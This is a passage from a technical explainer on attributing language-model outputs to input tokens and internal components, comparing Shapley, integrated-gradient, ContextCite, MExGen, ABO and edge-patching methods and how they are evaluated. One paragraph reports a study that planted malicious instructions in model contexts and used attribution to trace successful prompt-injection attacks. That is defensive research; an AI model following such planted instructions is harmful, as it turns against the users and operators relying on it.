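Kernel SHAP, from 2017, turns the calculation into a regression. It fits a linear model that predicts the metric from which tokens are present, and weights each subset by

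$$\pi(S) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}$$

The fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when all subsets are included. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets, where one token's effect is easiest to see. With fourteen tokens, a subset of one has 924 times the weight of a subset of seven. Computing Shapley values for a language model takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, according to the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

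*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the axioms can fail when the model samples its output. A token that never matters could then get a nonzero score because two runs happened to differ. A logit difference avoids this problem because it doesn't involve sampling.

### From whole tokens to small pieces

IG is the counterpart of the Shapley value for inputs that can change gradually. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out this extension of the Shapley value in the 1970s for games with a continuum of players.

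Suppose we cut the difference between each input and its baseline into $k$ equal pieces, treat every piece as a player, and give each input the total credit of its pieces. If $k$ is large and we add the pieces in random order, then when 30% of all pieces are in place, about 30% of each input's pieces are too. Almost every order therefore stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. Each new piece changes the output by roughly the slope times the size of the piece. Adding up the changes from an input's pieces gives the average slope along the line times the full difference, which is IG.

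The function $x_1^2x_2$ shows the transition, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Pieces per input | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| Infinitely many (IG) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

IG and the Shapley value give identical attributions when a function is a sum of products in which no input is squared or raised to a higher power. Both functions in the earlier table have this form, but language models don't, so the two methods will generally differ on them. IG runs the model on embeddings partway between the baseline and the prompt, while Shapley values use prompts in which each token is either fully present or absent.

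### Fitting a model to random removals

Documents with thousands of tokens are too long for any of this at the level of single tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score sentences instead:

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences.
2. Draw a random list of ones and zeros, and delete the sentences that get a zero.
3. Run the model on what is left, and record the probability $p$ of the response it originally gave.
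4. Repeat 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the list, and use its weights as the scores.

ContextCite uses the logarithm because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear model's predictions can fall outside that range. It fits the model with LASSO, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response. If many sentences each mattered a little, 32 runs wouldn't be enough to tell their effects apart.

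On question answering and news summaries, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat single removal, attention weights and the gradient norm. Input × gradient did worse than the gradient norm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 85% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack. This is a useful check because they knew which text had caused the response, although two of the three sets had only about twenty examples.

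The linear model can't represent interactions. If we fit it without the penalty to all four subsets of either function in the earlier table, it gives each token a weight of ½ and gets all four outputs wrong by 0.25. Its weights aren't Shapley values in general, because ContextCite samples all subsets with equal probability. For $x_1x_2x_3$, it would give each token ¼, while the Shapley value is ⅓.

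Interactions are probably more common between words than between sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words, the linear model predicted the effects of removal less accurately. They suggest that a response may depend on many words at once and that words depend more strongly on one another. Circuit discovery needs scores for words, so the lower accuracy matters more here than for citing sources.

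ContextCite can also give a low score to a sentence that supports the answer if the model already knows the fact. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity documents and putting passages from those documents in the prompt. ContextCite's scores shifted downwards after fine-tuning. For all four methods they tested, the rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical.

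This is redundancy between the prompt and the model's weights. Shapley values can't correct for it, because the model uses the same weights for every subset of the prompt. The low score would mislead a reader who wants to know which passage supports the answer, but it correctly reflects how little the output changes when the passage is deleted.

### From sentences down to words

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced MExGen in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* to score words in long contexts with fewer runs. It scores whole sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mixture. In an article with 40 sentences of 20 words each, removing every word in turn takes 800 runs. Removing every sentence in turn takes 40 runs, and if the top three are then split into words, the next round has 97 units to remove,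 for a total of 137 runs.

MExGen can use three scoring methods:

- Single removal takes one run per unit.
- C-LIME fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but never removes more than two or three units at once. It takes five to ten runs per unit.
- L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing a unit together with some of its neighbours, up to two units away. Its number of runs also grows in proportion to the number of units.

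The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, a Shapley method that groups tokens into spans and was allowed at least as many runs. MExGen's rankings did better in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, judged by how much the output changed after removing the top-ranked text. Single removal was close behind C-LIME and L-SHAP throughout. With Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, single removal scored 54.9, against 56.4 for C-LIME, 57.0 for L-SHAP and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. It may have come so close because redundancy is uncommon in these texts.

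MExGen can miss redundancy between sentences and between words. For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed sentences only one at a time. If two sentences state the same fact, both may score low, and MExGen then never scores their individual words. L-SHAP removes only nearby words together, so two mentions of a name six words apart can each still score zero.

### Learning the scores by optimisation

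Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) raises or lowers the attention to each token instead of removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, got the idea from a prompt that contained contradictory passwords. The model answered with the first one. When they increased attention to the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model answered with that password instead.

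ABO gives each token $j$ one number, $\alpha_j$, and adds it to that token's attention score in every head and layer before the softmax. It then adjusts all the numbers to minimize

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y) + \lambda\sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j)$$

where $y$ is the output token to explain, $p_\alpha(y)$ is its probability with the altered attention, and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term rewards biases that make $y$ more likely. The second penalizes large biases, so that only tokens that help should keep one. The optimization takes 50 to 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and the final biases are the scores. This costs about as much as IG.

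In a stress test with 1,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text, ABO put about twice as much of its total score on the relevant parts as the next-best method did. Zhang and colleagues also took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word, and increased the model's attention to that word by hand. They report that the model then solved 45. This suggests that attention biases can change answers, but it doesn't test ABO's scores, because people, rather than ABO, chose the words. Two of the six corrected answers printed in the paper are still wrong.

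The maths problems reveal a more basic difficulty. ABO measures which tokens could raise the probability of an output, but a circuit has to explain which tokens actually raised it. The model failed because it had overlooked a word, and more attention to that word made the right answer more likely. If ABO were used to explain the right answer, it would therefore tend to give a high score to a word the model had barely used.

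The penalty also has a technical problem. Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the softmax, so the final values depend partly on when the optimization stops. PEAP's mask rule also ignores a constant shift, so this wouldn't change the mask directly, though the scale of the scores still would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary from run to run.

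Sharing one bias across all heads is a limitation on IOI because a single number can't capture a token's different effects on different heads. More attention to the first "John" might help the duplicate token heads detect the repetition, but it would also make the name mover heads more likely to copy "John" into the output. Zhang and colleagues tried separate biases for each head and layer, but the optimization became unstable and the scores were no more accurate.

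### Prompts with missing words

Removing "Mary" from a prompt can leave an ungrammatical sentence, such as "When and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model may respond partly to the missing name and partly to the broken grammar. Because the score combines these effects, it may not fairly measure what "Mary" contributes. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal experiments for this reason.

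Shapley values make the problem worse. On average, half of the other tokens are missing when a token is added, which produces prompts such as "Mary John the, John drink to". The model's output on that string is weak evidence of how it handles English sentences. Removing one token at a time keeps the prompt much closer to the original, so there is a trade-off between realistic prompts and detecting redundancy. C-LIME's limit of two or three removals is a reasonable compromise. ContextCite largely avoids the problem because it removes whole sentences, so the remaining sentences are still complete.

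Deletion also causes a problem at the end of the prompt, because GPT-2 makes its prediction at the last position. Deleting the final "to" moves the prediction to "drink", and deleting every token leaves no position to predict from. The simplest solution is to keep the last token and score only the others.

An advantage of deletion is that a prompt with gaps still consists of real tokens, whereas IG's path passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any token. Filling the gaps with plausible words doesn't clearly help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had a BERT model choose replacements and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed filler such as an empty string.

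### Replacing words from a counterfactual

Replacing a token also changes what the score means. Deleting "Mary" measures the effect of having the name there, but replacing it with "Dan" measures the effect of having "Mary" rather than "Dan". Both prompts have a name in that place, so whatever the model does for names in general cancels out. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes the same trade-off for place names, where replacement gives plausible sentences but a different interpretation.

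This narrower question is usually the right one for circuits, because researchers use patching to answer the same question. The prompt keeps its length and grammar, and every position lines up with its counterpart in the other prompt.

It also means that exact Shapley values take little computation. Haklay and colleagues' counterfactual changes three tokens, "Mary" and the two mentions of "John", so there are three players and only eight prompts to run. All eight are ordinary sentences, such as "When Mary and David went to the store, John gave a drink to". The fifteen prompts that PEAP uses to build a schema would need 120 runs, compared with about 225 to patch every embedding separately. IG from the same counterfactual would take more computation.

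The eight outputs include those from the single replacements, so a researcher can compare the single-replacement results with the Shapley values without running the model again and see whether the two mentions of "John" depend on each other. The other eleven tokens still score zero, so PEAP would need another source of information to decide how to divide the words that both prompts share.

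## Tests of how well the methods rank tokens

Researchers test token scores by changing the prompt and checking whether the scores predicted the effect. The outcome depends on how many tokens they remove, what they replace them with and how they measure success. This is partly why input × gradient does better in some studies and integrated gradients (IG) does better in others.

### Deletion and insertion curves

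In a deletion test, the experimenter removes tokens from highest score to lowest and tracks the metric. A good ranking makes the metric fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or masked prompt and restores the tokens in the same order, so a larger area is better. Two simpler measures use a single cut-off, such as the top 20% of tokens. Comprehensiveness is the change in the metric when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how much of the original output is preserved when only those tokens are kept.

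These tests can disagree about which ranking is better. Suppose a metric is 10 if token A or token B is present, plus 4 if token C is present. With an empty baseline, IG and Shapley values both give A and B a score of 5 and C a score of 4, so the removal order is A, B, C. Removing each token on its own gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 4, so the removal order is C, A, B.

| Tokens removed or restored | Deletion: A, B, C | Deletion: C, A, B | Insertion: A, B, C | Insertion: C, A, B |
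|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

After one deletion, the ranking from single removal looks better, because removing A alone has no effect. After two, the ranking from IG and Shapley values looks much better. The insertion test reverses this pattern. Over the full curves, IG and Shapley values do slightly better on both tests, but a researcher who stopped after one deletion would have concluded the opposite. A circuit mask should include all three tokens, so neither ranking is clearly better for that purpose.

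The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines several cut-offs. Liu and colleagues remove the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measure how much the log-probability of the correct next token changes each time. They then average the changes at neighbouring cut-offs and weight each average by the gap between the cut-offs:

$$\text{AOPC} = 0.05\cdot\frac{d_5 + d_{10}}{2} + 0.10\cdot\frac{d_{10} + d_{20}}{2}$$

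Here $d_5$ is the change in log-probability after removing 5% of the tokens, and $d_{10}$ and $d_{20}$ are the changes after removing 10% and 20%. If these changes are −4, −6 and −10, the AOPC is 0.05 × (−5) + 0.10 × (−8) = −1.05. A more negative AOPC is better. The step from 10% to 20% has twice the weight of the step from 5% to 10%, so the result depends mostly on the larger removals. Even 20% of a fourteen-token prompt is fewer than three tokens.

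### Input × gradient against IG on six models

Liu and colleagues used AOPC to compare their Jacobian Scopes with input × gradient and IG on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which requires clues from earlier sentences. In IWSLT2017, a translation dataset, it predicts the end of an English translation from the German text and the translation so far.

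The main experiment replaced the removed tokens with zero vectors, and a repeat used padding tokens instead. Each table cell gives the AOPC for input × gradient first, then for IG.

| Model | LAMBADA, zeros | Translation, zeros | LAMBADA, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.28 / −1.19 | −1.04 / −1.04 | −1.61 / −1.36 | −1.46 / −1.27 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −1.12 / −0.69 | −0.77 / −0.61 | −1.32 / −0.77 | −1.02 / −0.70 |
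| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 / −1.71 | −1.35 / −1.36 | −2.06 / −2.06 | −2.09 / −2.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.39 | −1.11 / −1.12 | −1.81 / −1.80 | −1.80 / −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.56 / −0.69 | −1.36 / −0.87 | −0.80 / −0.81 | −1.03 / −1.02 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.70 / −1.50 | −1.17 / −1.34 | −0.51 / −0.51 | −0.43 / −0.42 |

With zero vectors, input × gradient did better in seven of the twelve settings and IG in three, with two ties. Three of the ten differences are only 0.01, about the size of the standard errors, so the counts make the pattern look more consistent than it is. IG's clearest advantage was on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

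When padding replaces the tokens, the two methods differ by more than 0.01 only on the two Llama models. The large gaps on Gemma-3 1B disappear, and so does IG's advantage on Gemma-3 4B. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, replacing random tokens with padding already gives −0.63, so this version of the test hardly distinguishes either method from chance. Input × gradient beats this version of IG fairly reliably on Llama, the two are equal on Qwen, and the result on Gemma depends on what replaces the tokens.

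Liu and colleagues computed IG with only 20 steps from a zero baseline, took gradients at the far end of each step, and scored each token by an L2 norm. They report no completeness residual, so readers can't tell whether 20 steps were enough. Coarse integration may explain part of the gap. But *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found that Qwen needed more steps than Llama, and IG did no worse than input × gradient on Qwen in this comparison.

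More steps might make IG's rankings worse. The first step in the benchmark is 5% of the way from zero, and a finer grid would include more of the very large gradients near the baseline. A signed version of IG with a better baseline might improve the rankings, but this benchmark doesn't include one.

The Jacobian Scopes did best overall. With zero vectors, the best of the three Scopes significantly beat the better of input × gradient and IG in ten of the twelve settings. One comparison was inconclusive, and IG won on Gemma-3 4B translation. With padding, a Scope was best or tied for best every time. This comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, and they used the same passages to pick the methods and to test them.

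### A random ranking for comparison

A large drop after deleting the top-ranked tokens may only mean that the model handles damaged text badly. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) control for this by comparing each ranking with random sets of tokens. They keep the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction remains. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution method beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

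One study tested attention weights and a gradient score on seven language models and four English datasets. It removed tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with text from other examples. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement text. The gradient score's win rate barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. A researcher's choice between the two methods would therefore have depended on how tokens were removed.

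Deletion doesn't always give the higher figure. On IMDB film reviews, which are much longer, the win rate for attention in Llama-3.2 was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement text. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input too much. They recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these were gradient scores, half of all the gradient results. Most were close to 50%, so they're better described as uninformative than misleading. Only two were below 40%, and the lowest was GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5%. In one example, the gradient score picked out "a" and "movie" in a review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive".

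Across three models, Basu and Chakraborty found essentially no correlation between the win rate and how well the highlighted words matched the ones people chose. Looking right to a reader, as the second explanation does, is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. To save memory, they did not test IG on models with 7 billion parameters or more.

### Letting the scores decide what to keep

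Deletion tests use only the order of the scores, while soft perturbation also uses their size. The experimenter scales the scores to between 0 and 1, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and replaces the others with zero vectors. The soft sufficiency score measures how close the output stays to the original. For soft comprehensiveness, the experimenter instead removes each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much the output changes.

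*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that methods with higher average scores keep more tokens. Suppose one method scores four tokens at 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The rankings are the same, but the first method keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second keeps 3. The second will usually get a higher sufficiency score because the model receives more of the prompt.

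The effect is large in practice. In the original test on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, IG kept about 18 words and random scores kept about 80. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132, better than IG (0.089) and every other established method Huang and Chan tried. Only their own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

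$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. In the example, an $\alpha$ of about 4.6 turns the second method's scores into 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, so the second method now keeps 1.2 tokens on average, like the first. Repeating the test for several values of $\pi$ gives a curve, and the area under it is the final result.

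Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, and no method was clearly best on sufficiency. The averages for IG and input × gradient differed by less than 0.015 on each measure for both models. IG used only 16 steps, so this is another comparison with a version of IG that takes little compute. For one of the models, IG's average comprehensiveness was no higher than that of random scores.

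Most methods also beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or whether the methods put the top few tokens in the wrong order. The second possibility would be more worrying for a mask that marks only a few tokens.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can also write a prompt in which they know which text matters. In a stress test published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues hid a sentence containing a made-up password in a long irrelevant passage, then asked Llama-2-7B for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the planted sentence and the question.

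They tested seven methods, including the gradient norm, input × gradient, a Shapley method and several based on attention, but not IG. All of them gave substantial weight to the irrelevant passage, which got more than half of the total even in the shortest prompts. Performance dropped sharply once prompts exceeded about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods performed close to one that gives every token the same score. At 10,000 tokens, the irrelevant text could get over 90% of the total. In an example from one of the methods, much of the misplaced weight fell on function words and punctuation.

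Some of this decline comes simply from having more irrelevant tokens. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 10 each and every irrelevant token scores 1. With 400 irrelevant tokens, the hit ratio is 1,000/1,400, or 71%. With 3,900, it is 1,000/4,900, or 20%, although every relevant token still ranks above every irrelevant one. The hit ratio therefore depends on more than ranking. But the naive method's ratio also falls in this example, from 20% to 2.5%, so the added tokens don't explain why some methods ended up close to the naive one. Those methods had a real problem.

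In the password task, we know which tokens matter, but the task is unusually simple because the model only has to copy a word. Zhang and colleagues' own method, ABO, did best on it. That doesn't show that ABO would find the second "John" in an IOI prompt, which matters because it repeats a name, not because the model copies it. The decline with length also hardly matters for circuit prompts, because they are so short.

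### Where integrated gradients did well

The best comparative result for IG comes from GrAInS, in which Nguyen and colleagues use token scores to steer models towards a preferred kind of answer. In each of 50 example questions, they find the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the other one. They replace each group with a baseline and record how the model's internal vectors change. From these changes they compute one direction per layer, which they add to the model's internal vectors while it answers new questions. The directions should work better if the scores pick out the right tokens, so accuracy after steering is an indirect test of the scores.

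They compared four ways of choosing the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, with this accuracy on three datasets:

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 48.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% |
| Random choice | 38.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 58.2% |
| IG | 47.4% | 60.9% | 70.9% | 59.8% |

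Nguyen and colleagues conclude that IG is the most reliable choice for steering. Its average was 4.4 points higher than the plain gradient's but only 1.6 points higher than SmoothGrad's, and SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. Even random tokens improved the average by 2.7 points, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on good attribution.

GrAInS used only five integration steps, fewer than in the benchmark where IG did badly. A coarse integral is evidently enough for some purposes, such as picking three tokens from each end of a ranking. Two other differences might matter more. GrAInS keeps the sign of each score, and it explains the difference between two answers rather than the logit of a single token. Circuit discovery often uses such a difference too.

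The study didn't test input × gradient, which also gives a signed score if one sums its entries. So we can't tell how much of IG's advantage comes from averaging gradients along the path and how much from multiplying by the embedding. The study also made this comparison on only one model. Finally, a better steering direction is only indirect evidence about a token's effect on the output.

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) studied prompts that teach a task through examples. It reports that IG reliably captured how much each example influenced the prediction. IG generally gave later examples higher scores, which matches earlier findings from methods that don't use gradients.

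Agreement between methods is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with known correct answers. *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which one example reveals more about the task than the others and the attribution method has to identify it. Scoring whole examples is also probably easier than scoring words, because errors on individual tokens can cancel when the token scores are added. PEAP requires information about which words matter, so scores for whole examples alone would not be enough.

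### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

All of these tests become harder when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B find several facts scattered through a long text, then used AttnLRP to rank the input tokens by their contribution to its answers. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant tokens were in the top tenth of the ranking. When it reasoned first, this fell to 9%, although it still answered correctly. A random ranking would put about 10% there, so the scores were no better than chance at finding the source text.

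The reasoning tokens receive most of the credit because the answer depends on them directly. This attribution is correct, but it doesn't identify which parts of the input mattered. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, repeats the attribution. It first scores the reasoning tokens by their contribution to the answer, then uses those scores as weights to trace the reasoning back to earlier tokens.

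Doing this one token at a time would be slow, but within an attention head, a source token sends the same value vector $v_j$ to every later position and only the attention weight changes. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights first:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the span of tokens to explain and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace is over 130 times faster than existing methods and that one extra round of tracing improves faithfulness. But FlashTrace's scores can't be negative, so they don't show which tokens work against the answer.

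A few rounds may also miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak routes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Tracing the Evidence* for models that combine images and text. In their example, the decisive part of a picture ranked 51st of 176 when they followed only the strongest route and 2nd when they added up all the routes. Most circuit studies avoid this problem for now because they explain a single next token after a short prompt.

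### What completeness can't tell you

Input × gradient often ranks tokens as well as IG does, even though it violates several axioms that IG satisfies. One reason is that a complete score can leave out information about how the model responds to a particular change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this.

They consider someone who knows only the attribution scores and has to decide how the output behaves near the actual input, for example whether it rises or falls as one feature increases. The theorem needs four conditions:

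1. The method satisfies completeness.
2. It is linear, so that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The model could be any member of a rich class of functions. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and neural networks easily meet this condition.
4. The baseline lies outside the region around the input that the question is about.

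Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing. If a rule is meant to detect that the output rises, its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it says so when this is true, over all models in the class. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it doesn't say so when the output falls. The theorem gives

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

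A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

An example with one feature, x, shows why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input be x = 2. One function rises from 0 to 1 with a constant slope of 0.5. Another rises from 0 to 3 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2 with a slope of −2. Both change by 1 in total, so completeness requires every such method to give x a score of 1 in both cases. But near the input, increasing x raises the first function and lowers the second, and no one can tell from the score alone which function it came from.

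The theorem covers IG and Shapley values, but it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish that their rankings are random on GPT-2 small or any other particular model. The theorem's first condition also fails when the computed scores are far from complete, as they were for IG on OLMoE.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every question. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of replacing the baseline with the input, so it is the right score for explaining that change. It may be unreliable when a researcher uses it to predict a different change, such as the effect of swapping "Mary" for "Dan" after measuring attributions from a zero baseline.

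The theorem isn't an argument for the gradient either. The gradient correctly distinguishes the two functions near x = 2 because it measures the local slope. But input × gradient estimates the second function's change from the baseline as 2 × (−2) = −4, when the true change is 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing the model's behaviour directly. If the task is to predict the effect of a word swap, running the model with that swap shows the effect without relying on any axioms.

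Satisfying the axioms also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In the example with tokens A, B and C, Shapley values satisfy all four of their axioms, but removing A alone has no effect, even though A is one of the two top-ranked tokens. The axioms determine how to share credit for a total change, and that division needn't match the order in which removing tokens has the largest effect.

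## Attribution to positions and edges inside the model

A circuit must separately represent each token position where the model does something distinct. Some of those positions hold unimportant words, so even a perfect token score would miss them. Methods that score the model's internal parts can find these positions, and researchers have tested these methods on circuits far more than they have tested token scores.

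### Important words and important positions

A word matters if changing its embedding changes the metric. A position matters if changing any of the internal vectors computed there, the first of which is the embedding, changes the metric. An important word therefore always makes its position important, but a position can be important even if its word isn't.

The indirect object identification (IOI) task shows the difference. Wang and colleagues picked out five single-token roles by hand, and according to Haklay and colleagues, those five are enough to build a faithful circuit. The appendix of the PEAP paper contains five masks to compare with these roles, for prompts such as "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", where the repeated name comes first.

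| Role | Token | Masks that mark it |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | "Michael" | 5 of 5 |
| The position after it | "and" | 2 of 5 |
| The other name | "Matthew" | 5 of 5 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | "Michael" | 5 of 5 |
| End of the prompt | "to" | 0 of 5 |

The masks find all the names but mostly miss the other two roles, which belong to the token after the first "Michael" and the final "to". In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, one group of heads copies information about the first "Michael" to the next token, "and", and heads at the second "Michael" use it to detect the repetition. That position is useful because it follows the first "Michael", so in prompts with the other name order, a word such as "went" fills the same role. The model assembles its answer at the final "to", which gets its own span only because the instructions to Claude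 require one.

The masks also mark some words outside the five roles, such as "afterwards", which has a 1 in three of the four prompts that contain it. Two of the prompts differ only in one name, yet the comma after "Then" has a 0 in the prompt with "Matthew" and a 1 in the prompt with "William". The comma comes before the name, so the model computes the same vectors at the comma in both prompts. Either later positions respond to the comma differently, or the other tokens' scores changed enough to move the threshold. Such inconsistency is probably why Claude is instructed to act only on tokens marked in many prompts.

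Missing "and" did no harm in this example, because Claude gave it a span anyway. But another schema printed in the same appendix puts "Jason and Crystal" in a single span, which merges three of the five roles. (Haklay and colleagues don't specify whether Claude had masks when it wrote that one.)

### Adding up the scores at a position

An obvious remedy is to score everything the model computes at a position. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes per position, counting the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each, and the position's score is the sum of their sizes:

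$$P(t) = \sum_u \left|\,\delta_{u,t}\cdot\nabla_{a_{u,t}} M\,\right|$$

Here $a_{u,t}$ is the output of node $u$ at position $t$, and $\delta_{u,t}$ is the difference between that output's counterfactual and original values. If both prompts end in "to", the embedding's term at the final position is zero, but the heads there produce different outputs in the two prompts, so their terms are nonzero.

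Summing absolute values keeps opposing effects at the same position from cancelling out. At the final "to", GPT-2 small has name mover heads that push the output toward the right answer and "negative name movers" that push it away. Suppose patching the first group lowers the metric by 2 and patching the second raises it by 1.5. A signed sum gives "to" a score of −0.5, so it would rank below a position with a single effect of −0.6. The sum of absolute values is 3.5.

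This sum counts some effects more than once. If a signal worth 1 passes through three nodes at the same position, each node can get the full credit, for a total of 3. The sum is therefore biased toward positions where the model works in many stages, and its value has no clear meaning.

Haklay and colleagues tried a score of this kind and got schemas much like those from input × gradient. This similarity is limited evidence that the choice of score doesn't matter, because the two scores should differ most at the end of the prompt, and the instructions already gave the last token its own span.

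### Averaging gradients inside the model

Attribution patching for edges relies on a single gradient, so it has the same trouble with saturation as gradient saliency. Hanna and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u\to v} = \delta_u\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

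where $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at $v$'s input. As in integrated gradients for tokens, the gradients come from $m$ blends of the two prompts, and each pass covers all edges at once. With $m = 1$, it is ordinary attribution patching.

Five integration steps were enough to find circuits, and even three gave similar ones, whereas token-level integrated gradients (IG) on language models can need hundreds. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer steps suffice because a circuit may not need an accurate integral, and because two similar prompts are closer together than a prompt and a zero baseline.

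Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric. KL divergence works for any task and does not require choosing answer tokens, but its gradient is exactly zero at the original prompt, so plain attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

There are several variants, which differ in what they blend:

- EAP-IG blends the two prompts' embeddings, so it needs $m$ passes however deep the model is.
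- A version by Samuel Marks and colleagues blends a node's own original and counterfactual outputs. It has to handle the layers one after another, so it takes longer in deeper models. It found about equally faithful circuits.
- A version in the code for *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* blends the outputs of all nodes at the same time. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except IOI.
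- The simplest variant has no path. It averages the gradient at the original prompt with the gradient at the counterfactual.

EAP-IG beat that last variant on only one of six tasks. Most of the improvement over attribution patching may therefore come from using a gradient at the counterfactual end rather than from following the path between the prompts. If the same is true for tokens, using two gradients could give most of the improvement that using fifty does.

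### Conductance

The formula for EAP-IG takes a shortcut. It multiplies the node's total change by the average gradient, but a node deep in the model may not change at a constant rate as the prompts blend. Conductance, which dates from 2018, pairs each gradient with the change that happened in that step:

$$C_u = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(a_u^{(k)} - a_u^{(k-1)}\right)\cdot\nabla_{a_u} M^{(k)}$$

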